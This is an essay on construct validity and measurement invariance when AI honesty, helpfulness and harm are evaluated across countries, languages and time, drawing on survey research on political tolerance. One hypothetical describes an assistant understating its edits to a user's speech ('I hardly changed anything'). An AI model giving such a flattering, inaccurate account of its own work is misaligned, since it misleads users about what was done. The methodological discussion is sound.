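# Construct validity across populations and over time in the measurement of AI behaviour

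## What it means for a measure to keep its meaning

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as the amount of some abstract property. Psychologists call such a property a construct. Examples include intelligence, anxiety, and the honesty, helpfulness and harmfulness of an AI system. Evaluators can't observe constructs directly, so they count particular answers and acts by some rule and infer the property from the count. That inference becomes harder when they compare countries, groups of users or years, because people in different places and periods disagree about what makes an answer honest or a harm serious. Psychologists, political scientists and educational testers have worked on this problem for decades, and people who evaluate AI have recently begun to borrow their methods.

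### One difference, four explanations

Take an invented case. A company offers the same AI assistant in two countries, A and B. In each country an evaluator puts 2,000 test prompts to the assistant, worded for local users, and local raters mark the answers. They find "serious harm" in 100 answers in country A, or 5%, and in 180 answers in country B, or 9%. With samples this large, chance is an unlikely cause. (With 200 prompts per country, the same percentages would be compatible with luck.)

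The most obvious explanation for the gap is that the assistant behaves worse in country B, perhaps because its developers did most of their safety work in country A's language and little of it carried over. If so, the gap is real and the developers should fix the assistant.

But harm may also involve different acts or statements in one of the countries. Suppose people in A mostly lose their savings through informal lending circles. Prompts about bank fraud would not cover those losses, and A's 5% would be too low. The scoring rule can also overstate harm, for example by counting bluntness as abuse when people in B consider it ordinary manners.

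The raters may also differ. Two groups can read the same answer, agree about what it would do to a user, and still disagree about whether to call the damage "serious". A rater's standard, or threshold, is the point at which they start to use a label.

Finally, the definition of "serious harm" may have changed between tests. If the evaluator tested A in spring, then widened the definition to include financial loss before testing B in autumn, the two percentages measure different things under the same name.

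Depending on the cause, the remedy is to retrain the assistant, rewrite the prompts, correct the ratings or rescore the old answers. Several causes can operate at once, and their effects can partly cancel out.

### Constructs, items and indicators

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the classic account of construct validity. A committee of the American Psychological Association had introduced the term for tests that no single outside criterion can check. Cronbach and Meehl treated how far a test is "culture-free" as one of the questions of construct validity. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, later argued that construct validity is the only kind of validity. Testers took from his work the names of two problems: construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where the score picks up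 something else.

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute that is assumed to show in test performance. The standard claim about a construct is that someone with the attribute will, with some probability, act in manner Y in situation X. One of their examples is a scale of attitudes toward the church, on which churchgoers should score higher than other people. If they did not, there would be reason to doubt the scale. But attendance is only one way the attitude shows. Where believers worship at home, the attitude might be just as strong, but attendance would be a poor sign of it.

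An indicator is anything observable that an evaluator scores as a sign of the construct, such as attendance in that example or a rater's mark on an answer. An item is one test question, prompt or scenario together with its scoring rule.

A test item that works well for one use can be biased in another. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) mentions a mathematics problem about the weight of snow on a roof. It may work well in a Colorado classroom, but testers would regard it as biased in an examination that compares Colorado with Florida, because a pupil's familiarity with snow could affect the score even though the mathematics is the same. For this reason, the professional standards for testing attach validity to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, not to the test itself.

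Shepard discusses a narrower definition from Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They accept that a test can be valid in this sense and still be biased. Shepard objects that courts, parents and policymakers take "valid" to mean that a test is also unbiased. The wider definition is more useful for comparing populations, because a test of harm could respond to real harm in two countries, and so be valid in the narrow sense, yet give consistently higher scores in one of them for the same amount of harm.

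### Measurement invariance

A measure keeps its meaning across groups if equal amounts of the construct give the same distribution of scores in every group. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the definition that William Meredith published in 1993. With slightly different letters it is:

P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ)

X is the score, θ (theta) is the true amount of the construct in whatever is being tested, and G is the group. P is a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible score, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the distribution of scores given both the amount of the construct and the group, and the right side is the distribution given the amount alone. If the two sides are equal, then once θ is known, learning the group does not improve a prediction of the score. G can also stand for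 the year of testing, in which case the equation describes a measure that keeps its meaning over time.

Invariance does not require groups to have the same average score. Some arithmetic on the invented case makes the difference plain. Suppose that every answer either is seriously harmful or is not, so that θ has only two values. Then:

reported rate = (share of harmful answers × chance that a harmful answer gets a flag) + (share of harmless answers × chance that a harmless answer gets a flag)

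Three quite different situations produce the same 5% and 9%:

| Situation | Truly harmful answers, A / B | Chance of a flag if harmful, A / B | Chance of a flag if harmless, A / B | Reported rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant behaves worse in B | 5% / 10% | 81% / 81% | 1% / 1% | 5% / 9% |
| The scoring rule misses local forms of harm in A | 10% / 10% | 41% / 81% | 1% / 1% | 5% / 9% |
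| Raters in B have a lower threshold | 5% / 5% | 81% / 85% | 1% / 5% | 5% / 9% |

Invariance holds only if the assistant really behaves worse in B. The reported rates cannot show whether it does, so the evidence must come from other sources, such as answers scored by raters in both countries or statistical tests that estimate θ from the remaining items. Equal rates would not establish invariance either, because if both countries had reported 5%, the true shares could still have been 5% and 10%.

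The table omits changes of definition because the equation applies only when there is a single θ. If "serious harm" was defined one way in spring and another in autumn, there are two θs, and invariance cannot be tested until someone rescores the answers under one definition.

### How a score for AI behaviour comes about

In a typical test of a language model (an AI system that produces text), someone writes a prompt, the model responds, and a rater, or a second AI model acting as judge, marks the response against written criteria and a threshold. A formula then combines the marks into one number, often a simple percentage. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) traces four levels from a loose concept to a finished score, and counts annotation guidelines, scoring rules and aggregation procedures as parts of the measuring instrument. On that view, an evaluator who replaces the judge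 model has changed the instrument, even if every prompt stays the same.

Differences in scoring standards can greatly change a test's results. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five published harm tests, all of which derive their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. Each of 13 openly available models answered every test's prompts once, and all five tests' scoring procedures rated those same answers, giving 25 combinations of prompts and scoring procedure. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that test's own procedure rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. The scoring software applied different standards, as human raters can. ForbiddenQuestions counts nearly anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench, which gave the 12% figure,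 requires specific harmful detail.

Over the whole experiment, swapping the scoring procedure changed the unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). The pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. Their design does not show whether the judge model, the criteria or the threshold contributed most to the scoring effect. The tests ranked the models in much the same order for fraud, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement). The average was only 0.29 for privacy, so the privacy tests may have little in common beyond the category name.

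### Four populations

Wallach and colleagues also insist that evaluators specify the population a measurement is about and re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. In AI evaluation, "population" can mean users, raters, language versions of a test, or the models themselves.

Users' laws and customs determine which answers are harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes and partner offices tested two models in ten languages. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt, meant to test for misuse of copyrighted work, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian copyright in Eliot's work had expired at the start of 2016, so the prompt could not test for infringement by these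 users.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) models harm ratings, allowing for differences between individual raters and between items. For raters in the baseline demographic groups, it estimates that ratings from the "African-Islamic" cultural zone are 0.43 points higher than those from the reference zone, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.72. The coefficient does not distinguish between raters expecting worse consequences and raters using the scale more severely.

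Judge models are raters too, and in the joint exercise they did worse in some languages than in others. Their labels differed from those of human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.9% in Farsi. All three figures exceed the four-point gap between countries A and B, although errors in opposite directions would partly cancel in a total. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation and declined only later, or never declined outright, perhaps because a flat refusal can seem impolite. Vij and colleagues report that the judge model missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, so it mis-scored a form of refusal common in Farsi.

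Scores from different language versions of a test are comparable only if the translated test still measures the same thing. A small experiment by an independent researcher resembles the invented case. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 harmful requests to one model in English and, by machine translation, in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model labelled none of the English answers unsafe, but between 6.7% and 10.7% of the answers in each of the other languages. The pooled difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Gaikwad says the experiment cannot show how much of it comes from translation faults, errors by the labelling model, thin training data or cultural framing. He also discarded a set of copyright prompts because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. A clean record in Yoruba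 would have reflected this inability, which is a clear example of construct-irrelevant variance.

Even the unit of measurement can vary. Some tests of bias compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that models split the same content into very different numbers of tokens in different languages, which puts these scores on different scales.

When models are the test-takers, they form the population, θ belongs to the model, and G might be a model family or a type of training. Sühr and colleagues argue against assuming invariance between models. Their example is MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal material would raise a model's average score, but it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become more generally intelligent. It is also unclear what the population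 is. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many derived from a handful of originals, and no one has established what a representative sample would look like.

One reply is that a benchmark can rank models usefully without measuring any trait, and Sühr and colleagues largely accept this. When researchers have rebuilt a test from scratch, the rankings have often held even though the scores shifted. But this does little to support the comparison between A and B, which involves only one model and a claim about the size of two percentages. The users, the raters and the language also all change together in that comparison.

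### How often benchmark authors argue for validity

The broadest evidence on current practice comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models. The review searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. Software and then human reviewers narrowed some 46,000 articles to 445, and 29 experts coded these for the phenomenon under study, the task, the scoring and the claims.

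Of these papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. About half of the definitions were contested. The article reports 47.8%, but the counts in its appendix (225 contested, 203 widely agreed) imply slightly more than half. Benchmarks for alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, often measured contested phenomena such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, and even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of these papers could not have ruled out chance as the cause of a gap like the one between A and B.

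The coding involved a good deal of judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review. Neither limitation seems large enough to overturn the finding that nearly half the papers in the review lacked validity arguments.

Evidence about invariance is even scarcer. Researchers have long tested whether psychological scales and surveys are invariant across languages, but according to *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), nobody appears to have done so systematically for language-model benchmarks. One technical difficulty is that the classical methods compare groups at equal levels of ability, and ability is hard to determine when the language of the test itself changes how well a model performs.

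## Defining honesty, helpfulness or severity so that the form can vary

To test for invariance, an evaluator compares the scores of groups at equal amounts of a construct, so the construct needs a definition that applies in every group. That definition can't be a list of forbidden acts, because the acts that deceive or injure people differ from place to place. It also can't be so loose that almost any result would fit it. Political scientists have had the same problem defining "democracy" and "tolerance". Their long argument over whether Americans grew more tolerant after the 1950s produced a solution that AI evaluators can borrow, though it has known defects.

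### From a loose concept to a score

Adcock and Collier (2001) distinguish four levels in *Measurement Validity*. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the explicit definition that a researcher adopts from that range. Indicators are the procedures for applying the definition to particular cases, and scores are the results. Measurement is valid when the scores make sense as statements about the systematized concept.

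Adcock and Collier use the example of Mexico before 2000, the year the long-dominant party lost the presidency. If an index gives the country 5 out of 10 for democracy and a critic objects, the critic may mean that the indicator fails to capture the index's own definition, or that the definition omits something democracy ought to include. Adcock and Collier treat only the first as a measurement problem. The same ambiguity arises when someone complains that an AI harm test misses financial scams. If the evaluator's definition of harm includes financial loss, new prompts will fix the test. If it covers only physical injury, the complaint is about the definition, and better prompts won't answer it.

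An indicator that works in one setting may fail in another even though the definition stays the same. Adcock and Collier describe a five-country study of political participation by Nie, Powell and Prewitt. Party membership meant roughly the same thing in four of the countries but something different in the United States, so they counted involvement in election campaigns there instead. Historians of democracy have a similar problem with time. By the late twentieth century, scholars considered universal suffrage essential to full democracy, but few people in the nineteenth century did, and a modern checklist would exclude the classic early cases in Europe. Some researchers therefore score each period by its own norms.

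Sometimes an adjustment is enough to make figures comparable. Moene and Wallerstein wanted to compare countries' public spending on people outside the labour force. Public health spending went largely to such people in the United States but to workers and non-workers alike in other countries, so Moene and Wallerstein scaled down the other countries' health figures.

Local adaptation isn't always an improvement. Many scholars of recent democratization apply one minimal definition of democracy everywhere because they care about formal procedures, whatever those procedures mean locally. Similarly, an evaluator checking whether an assistant ever reveals a stored password can use one scoring rule for every country.

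Wallach and colleagues apply the four levels to generative AI. In their running example, an evaluator wants to know how much of a system's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeans people. The evaluator narrows it by choosing groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then searching social psychology and sociolinguistics for observable signs, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases. To complete the definition, the evaluator specifies which patterns to count and how to combine the counts (here, by adding them). The evaluator waits until then to choose annotators, who might be sociolinguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers, and to write their instructions.

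Wallach and colleagues value this order partly because it lets people who don't build AI systems help debate the definitions. Someone reading the draft might notice that the patterns omit common slurs, which more annotator training wouldn't fix. The patterns also need checking in each language. An owl suggests wisdom in English, but the Hindi word for owl is a common insult meaning "fool". Adding up the counts treats every pattern as equally demeaning, which could be roughly true in one language and badly wrong in another.

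### The dispute over political tolerance

In 1954, at the height of American anti-communism, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked the public whether a communist, a socialist or an atheist should be free to give a speech, teach at a college or have a book in the local library. Stevens (2019), in *Intolerance and Repression in the United States a Half-Century After McCarthyism*, reports that only 2.3% of Stouffer's 4,933 respondents would not have restricted an admitted communist's rights in any way.

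When the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, began asking Stouffer's questions in the 1970s, the answers had become much more permissive. Bobo and Licari (1989), in *Education and Political Tolerance*, cite an analysis that put the overall rise between 1954 and the early 1970s at 22%, of which rising education accounted for 4%. Stouffer had predicted such an increase.

Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus argued in *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* (1979) that people can tolerate only what they oppose. Someone who has nothing against communists isn't tolerating them by letting them speak. Since fewer Americans feared communists by the 1970s, permissive answers might reflect reduced fear rather than a stronger commitment to free speech. They therefore let each respondent name a political group he or she strongly opposed, then asked about that group's rights.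 With this method they found little change in tolerance since the 1950s and called the reported rise illusory.

A little arithmetic shows why Stouffer's questions can't settle the matter:

share who would allow the speech = (share who oppose communists × chance that an opponent allows it) + (share who don't oppose them × chance that a non-opponent allows it)

Gibson (2008), in *Intolerance and political repression in the United States*, compared surveys from 1954 and 2005. According to Good Authority's *Is Joe McCarthy still with us?*, 68% of respondents in 1954 and 54% in 2005 would have refused to let a communist give a speech. If everyone else would have allowed it, the share willing to do so rose from 32% to 46%. Suppose, for illustration, that in both years 25% of opponents of communism and 95% of other people would have allowed the speech. If opponents made up 90% of the public in 1954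 and 70% in 2005, the overall shares would be exactly 32% and 46%, even though opponents had become no more tolerant.

A question about the least-liked group removes this ambiguity, because every respondent is an opponent of the group they are asked about. Gibson asked about both communists and the least-liked group, and about the same share of respondents would refuse to allow a speech in each case. So in 2005 nearly half of opponents would allow a speech. In 1954 at most 32% of communism's opponents would have, assuming they were no more permissive than everyone else. This suggests a real but modest rise in tolerance, and Gibson likewise concludes that intolerance may have declined somewhat. His comparison ends three decades later than that of Sullivan and colleagues, so it doesn't refute their finding for the 1970s.

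Two assumptions weaken both comparisons. Nobody in 1954 asked respondents to choose a target, so researchers have to assume that communists were then so widely disliked that Stouffer's questions measured the same thing. They must also assume that people find their chosen targets about as objectionable as respondents found communists in 1954. But "least liked" is only a ranking. A person with mild dislikes and a person with violent hatreds can each name a least-liked group, and their answers count as equivalent.

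### Did the new measure change the conclusions?

In 1992 James Gibson compared the two techniques and found that the characteristics that predicted tolerance on one measure generally predicted it on the other. He accepted the fixed questions for comparing people at one time but not for tracking tolerance over the years (Stevens, 2018, *The Skeptics are Wrong Part 3*).

Sullivan and colleagues found that education had no direct effect on tolerance once respondents chose their own targets. They suspected that educated people had looked tolerant because they objected less to the left-wing groups in Stouffer's questions. Bobo and Licari tested this with the 1984 General Social Survey, which asked about five groups from both left and right and, for four of them, whether the respondent disapproved of the group. Among people who disliked a group, the more educated were still more tolerant of it.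 Their design also meets Sullivan's definition, but by keeping the target fixed, measuring opposition separately and analysing only the opponents.

*Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era* (Mutz, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that a measure can remain reliable when its target changes. A panel of Americans answered tolerance questions four times between February 2020 and October 2022, each time picking their least-liked group from a list of nine left-leaning and nine right-leaning groups. Of those who took part in all four rounds, 56% switched groups at least once. Yet the measure's reliability, or freedom from random error, was 0.69 for the first three rounds and 0.73 for the last three, compared with an average of 0.72 for the General Social Survey's fixed questions in an earlier panel.

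Mutz reads the stable scores as a sign that the questions measured the same construct whichever group people had in mind. This is good evidence, though not conclusive, because a lasting habit of agreeing with survey statements would also keep scores stable.

The choice of measure has mattered more in recent years. Liberals were more tolerant than conservatives on the fixed questions of the 1970s. In Mutz's data, Democrats were less tolerant of their least-liked groups than Republicans were of theirs. Part of that gap could come from the targets, since 65% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans chose a racist group. However, Mutz found that Democrats were also less tolerant than independents when the chosen group was not racist. *Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States* (Chong, Citrin and Levy, 2022) finds that the old links between tolerance and ideology, education and age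 have weakened or reversed for offensive speech about race, gender and religion. Gibson's reassuring result of 1992 may have held only while Americans still worried about the fixed groups.

Sniderman (2023), in *Political Realism*, calls the least-liked method dominant and says many researchers consider it mandatory, although he favours another approach. But according to Mutz, no ongoing survey has adopted the least-liked method, so the only long trend still comes from questions about the fixed groups.

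### Fixing the role and letting the form vary

Sullivan and colleagues made three decisions that carry over to AI evaluation. They required the target to be something the respondent opposes, let its identity vary, and set a rule for finding it before anyone answered a question about rights. Shamir and Sullivan (1983), in *The Political Context of Tolerance*, argued that this strategy is ideal for comparing cultures, and used it in the United States and Israel.

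The rule needs as much care as the definition. One study put the Black Panthers and the Symbionese Liberation Army on its list of groups when both had recently engaged in violence. Mutz objects that respondents might refuse such groups a platform because they oppose violence, which isn't intolerance of the groups' ideas.

An evaluator could make the same decisions for honesty, helpfulness and severity as follows:

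| Construct | Role that every instance must play | What may vary | Rule to fix before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (scored by its failures) | The assistant leads a user to believe something that its own information contradicts | Topic, wording, polite formulas | Local informants say what a listener would believe after the answer |
| Helpfulness | The answer brings the user closer to an aim the user has | The aim, tone, length, directness | Users write down their aim, and what would count as progress, before they see an answer |
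| Severity | Someone suffers a loss of a given size | The act and the way it leads to the loss | People with local knowledge list the likely consequences of each act |

Adcock and Collier ask researchers to spell out a concept's parts and its relation to neighbouring concepts, which takes more than a one-sentence definition. Honesty, for instance, differs from accuracy, because an assistant that repeats an error in its training data is wrong without being dishonest. The definition of honesty also excludes some conduct that people call honest. Returning a lost wallet, for example, is a familiar field test of honesty but involves no assertion.

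### White lies and modest lies

People in many places accept white lies, such as telling a friend that you love a disappointing present. Under the definition in the table, the remark counts as dishonest if the friend believes it. "Fine, thanks" in answer to "How are you?" usually doesn't, because few listeners conclude anything about the speaker's health from it. The words alone don't determine whether a remark is dishonest, so the rule is to ask local informants what a listener would conclude.

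Lies told out of modesty are harder to classify. In 1997 the psychologist Kang Lee and colleagues told stories to Chinese and Canadian children aged seven, nine and eleven. In some stories a child did a good deed and then either admitted or denied it when a teacher asked who had done it. The Chinese children judged the denial less harshly than the Canadian children did, and gave less credit for the truthful answer. When the deed was bad, both groups approved of telling the truth and disapproved of lying.

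The children were judging how good or bad a statement was, so their answers do not show that honesty means something different to the two groups. In both countries, the teacher in the story ends up with a false belief, so the denial is equally deceptive. The groups differ in how strongly they disapprove of it. Raters asked "Was this answer honest?" may mix judgements of deception and disapproval, so an evaluator should ask separately whether the answer would mislead the user and whether that would be acceptable.

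The distinction matters for AI because a developer may hold its assistant to a stricter standard than its users hold one another. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic rules out even the white lie about the unwanted gift. Suppose an assistant replaces most of the text of a user's speech and, when thanked, replies, "I hardly changed anything". Users in some places might find the reply gracious, but it would still break Anthropic's rule if they believed it. An evaluator can reasonably measure compliance with the rule or users' approval, but a single "honesty score" that combines them would be hard to interpret.

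### Helpfulness relative to the user's aims

Two tenants ask an assistant for a letter about a leaking roof. One wants to threaten legal action. The other rents from a cousin and wants the roof repaired without a quarrel. A blunt letter citing the housing code would help only the first tenant, but a rater who didn't know their aims might give it the same mark in both cases. If blunt letters are useful more often in country A than in country B, a fixed scoring rule that rewards bluntness would make the assistant look less helpful in B when it writes gentler letters there. If it writes equally blunt letters in both countries, the rule would hide that it is less helpful in B.

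Writing the aims down in advance also prevents raters from inventing an aim that suits the answer. But people misjudge what they need, and a good adviser sometimes tells them so. An evaluator could therefore let users revise their aims after a conversation, provided the evaluator keeps both versions and states in the scoring rule which one counts.

When a user's aim is harmful, as a fraudster's is, calling a refusal "truly" helpful makes helpfulness partly a measure of harmlessness. Adcock and Collier discuss a parallel case. Anyone who wants to study whether democracy goes with economic equality has to leave equality out of the definition of democracy. An evaluator who wants to know how much a safety measure reduces usefulness should likewise score an answer that helps the fraudster as both helpful and harmful, on two separate scales.

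### Severity as the size of a loss

An assistant that reveals a person's religion or sexuality may cause mild embarrassment in one place and an arrest in another. Some countries punish same-sex relations with prison or death. A rater in a tolerant city may consider the disclosure trivial, and a hostile rater may think the person deserved exposure, but neither opinion changes what happens to the person.

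One way to write this down is as an expected loss:

severity of an act in a place = sum, over the possible consequences, of (chance of the consequence in that place × size of the loss)

Severity scores share a common scale only if the size of each loss is the same everywhere, though its probability may differ between places. In an invented example, an evaluator sets the loss at 100 for imprisonment, 40 for rejection by one's family and 20 for dismissal from a job. If disclosure leads to these with probabilities of 0%, 5% and 2% in country A, its severity there is 0 + 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. If the probabilities are 10%, 30% and 20% in country B, its severity there is 10 + 12 + 4 = 26. The same sentence from the assistant therefore does about eleven times as much expected harm in B as in A.

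The fixed loss sizes are the most questionable part of the definition. Rejection by one's family may be a greater loss where relatives provide housing and income. The evaluator can account for some of this difference by listing homelessness and lost income as separate consequences, each with its own probability. Any remaining disagreement is about how bad the losses are, and the evaluator should report how much the results change when the losses are assigned other sizes. Raters' differing thresholds for the label "severe" are separate from the definition.

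### Can a flexible definition fail?

A critic could object that if a definition allows the form to vary, evaluators can explain away any result. For example, an evaluator might find twice as many dishonest answers in country B as in country A, decide that half of those in country B were local courtesy, and report no difference. That decision might be correct, but if the evaluator makes it after seeing the scores, no result could have counted against the claim that the assistant is equally honest in both countries.

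Stevens's 2018 essay on tolerance among American students shows how much the choice of examples can affect a comparison between groups. It used a survey in which students marked which of 64 kinds of speaker they might want their college to disinvite. Stevens took the speakers that very liberal and very conservative students rejected most often, then replaced three that both sides rejected (sexists, racists and Holocaust deniers). On these lists, an average of 55% of very liberal students and 21% of very conservative ones would consider withdrawing an invitation. Stevens then tried pairs of comparable speakers from each side, such as Barack Obama and Sarah Palin. The gap shrank considerably, and for two of the five pairs the two sides' responses mirrored each other. Stevens explains each step, but a reader can't tell which comparison Stevens would have chosen before seeing the percentages.

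If the evaluator fixes the rule beforehand, the results can contradict the evaluator's expectations. Respondents in the 1970s could have been much more tolerant of their chosen targets than Sullivan and colleagues expected, and the 2005 survey did produce a result that fits poorly with the claim of no progress. For honesty, the evaluator can also test whether informants classified the answers correctly. If they did, users who read the "deceptive" answers should do worse on factual questions afterwards than users who read the "courteous" ones, in both countries. If those users don't do worse, the rule has failed and the evaluator should report that.

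### Rival conceptions of honesty

Another objection is that no neutral definition exists. Some people think honesty means never creating a false belief, others think it means never stating a falsehood, and others think it means telling the truth to the people who are owed it. An evaluator who picks one of these definitions seems to take sides.

Looking back on his work with Collier, Adcock argues that no definition is inherently right and that researchers should justify their choice of definition by the purpose of the research. Critics reply that this approach favours meanings that matter to the researcher and neglects those that matter to the people under study. Adcock considers the criticism overstated, since he and Collier had allowed that a definition may need to reflect those people's own viewpoint. The critics' concern is still reasonable for an AI system used by the public, because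 the developer's purposes may differ from those of its users.

Adcock and Collier note that a word's accepted meanings limit its plausible definitions at any given time. An evaluator who defined honesty as agreement with the user would be misusing the word. The practical course is to score the same answers under each plausible definition. If the assistant does worse in country B than in country A whether honesty means avoiding false beliefs or avoiding false statements, the philosophical disagreement over the definition doesn't affect that comparison. If the order of the countries reverses from one definition to the other, the evaluator has two findings and should report each with its definition.

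### When one word covers two constructs

Sometimes no single role covers all the cases. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori warned in 1970 against "concept stretching", which means applying a concept to new cases by letting its meaning become vague. In his view, the legitimate way to cover more cases is to drop a defining attribute openly and accept a broader, less specific concept. If one community's word for honesty chiefly means truthfulness and another's chiefly means loyalty to kin, a concept that covers both may have to be as broad as "good conduct", and a score for that would no longer measure honesty.

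The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman used the term "category fallacy" for a related error, which is to apply a diagnosis developed in one culture to another where nobody has shown that it forms a coherent condition. Some patients in South Asia, for example, suffer from anxiety about losing semen. Kleinman imagined a psychiatrist from the region translating a questionnaire about this anxiety and using it to survey Americans. Interviewers could follow the instructions perfectly and produce a prevalence figure, but the figure wouldn't correspond to any illness that Americans recognise. Good agreement between raters therefore doesn't prove that a construct exists in a population.

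Data can help decide whether to split a construct. Bobo and Licari found a strong common dimension of tolerance across different groups and acts. *Pluralistic Intolerance in America* (1986) found that people who support repressing left-wing groups also tend to support repressing right-wing ones. Both results favour treating tolerance as one construct whose targets vary. But *Measuring Political Tolerance and General Support for Pro–Civil Liberties Policies* (2013) concludes that tolerance of particular groups and general support for civil liberties are not interchangeable. A person may favour wider police powers over everyone without wanting to silence any particular group.

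A reasonable working rule for AI evaluation is to split a construct if describing its role requires an "or" between unrelated conditions, or if its supposed forms have different causes and consequences. A low correlation between two items is not enough to justify a split, since one of them may be a bad item.

### When the definition itself changes

Even a good definition may need revision. In the late twentieth century, scholars who defined democracy by its procedures noticed that some Latin American countries held free elections while the military kept control of important areas of policy. Those countries scored well on the existing measures, so some scholars added a requirement that elected governments have real power to rule. Adcock and Collier call this a "friendly amendment" because it captured the original idea more fully instead of replacing it, but it still lowered the scores of countries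 where nothing had changed.

AI developers also revise their definitions. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, was published in May 2024 and had no separate rule against sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The February 2025 version had one, in the same chapter as the rule against lying. If an assistant overpraised a weak poem, an evaluator using the 2024 version might have marked the answer down for being unhelpful, if at all, while one using the 2025 version could count it as a failure of honesty. The assistant's honesty score would then fall even if its answers stayed the same. As with the spring and autumn tests of "serious harm", the old answers need rescoring, so the evaluator has to record which version the definition came from.

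## Choosing test items for each population

After defining the construct, an evaluator needs prompts or situations that elicit it in each country. They can use identical items everywhere, translate the items, adapt them to local life, or add locally written items to a shared set. Varying the items more between countries can make them fit each population better, but it also adds possible causes of differences in scores. Two teams' dispute over lost wallets and the honesty of Chinese citizens is a good test of how to handle this trade-off.

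### Four ways to choose items

Identical items allow the most direct comparison, since a difference in results can't come from differences in wording. They fail when an act indicates the construct in one place but not in another, as with party membership in the five-country study of political participation.

Translating existing test items costs little, and because each item has a counterpart in every language, the evaluator can see exactly which ones gave different results. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asia, most multilingual safety tests rely mainly on translated English data. However, *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that a translated test keeps the English original's assumptions about what the harms are. A fraud common in Jakarta but unknown in Chicago will be missing from the Indonesian version, however good the translation. Translation can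 also alter the harm itself. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites work in which harms made up of several elements often changed meaning in translation, so safety systems missed them.

Adapted items keep the purpose of the original and change the setting. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, told its translators to aim for cultural equivalence instead of word-for-word accuracy, and not to soften harmful requests. Reviewers then checked 50 to 100 prompts per language. However, an adapter may change more than the setting. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a standard set of harmful English prompts for seven African languages. One original prompt is a request for a guide to cheating in online exams. The adapted version is a question about what tactics schools use to cheat in two Ugandan school examinations.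 The adaptation changed the country but also made the school the cheat, and a model might reasonably treat the new question as a request for information. Akinode and colleagues acknowledge that their adapted prompts are not directly equivalent to the originals.

The political scientists Przeworski and Teune (1966), in *Equivalence in Cross-National Research*, proposed a compromise in which each country's scale combines two sets of indicators. The first set is identical in every country, and its indicators must correlate, so that people who score high on one tend to score high on the others. The researcher then adds indicators specific to each country and checks them against the identical set. Janda (1980), in *Political Parties*, quotes Przeworski and Teune's criterion for equivalence, which is that the indicators have a similar structure, meaning that they relate to one another in much the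 same way in each country. *A note on measuring political participation in comparative research* applied the method to a large set of political activities and found it preferable to using identical indicators alone.

This method depends heavily on the shared core. If the core leans towards one country's form of the construct, good local items may correlate poorly with it, and the researcher will discard them. Correlation is also misleading when two acts are substitutes. Suppose that 80% of employees are honest, that half of these report a lost wallet by email and the other half by phone, and that the dishonest do neither. Anyone who does either act is honest, yet the correlation between the two acts is −0.67 because nobody does both. Counting a report by either channel gives the right answer, 80%.

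An AI evaluator who tests only one assistant has no differences between test-takers to correlate, so the check requires running the shared and local items on a range of models.

### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues' *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019) tested whether people behave less honestly when dishonesty pays more. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, theatres, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. They told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street, then left. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a grocery list, business cards with the owner's name and email address and, in the main experiment, a key. Some also held local currency worth $13.45, adjusted for purchasing power. The main outcome was whether anyone emailed the owner within 100 days.

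On average, employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money, and the pattern held in 38 of the 40 countries. Email is a sensible measure for this comparison because the two kinds of wallet were assigned to employees at random, so email habits were about the same in both groups.

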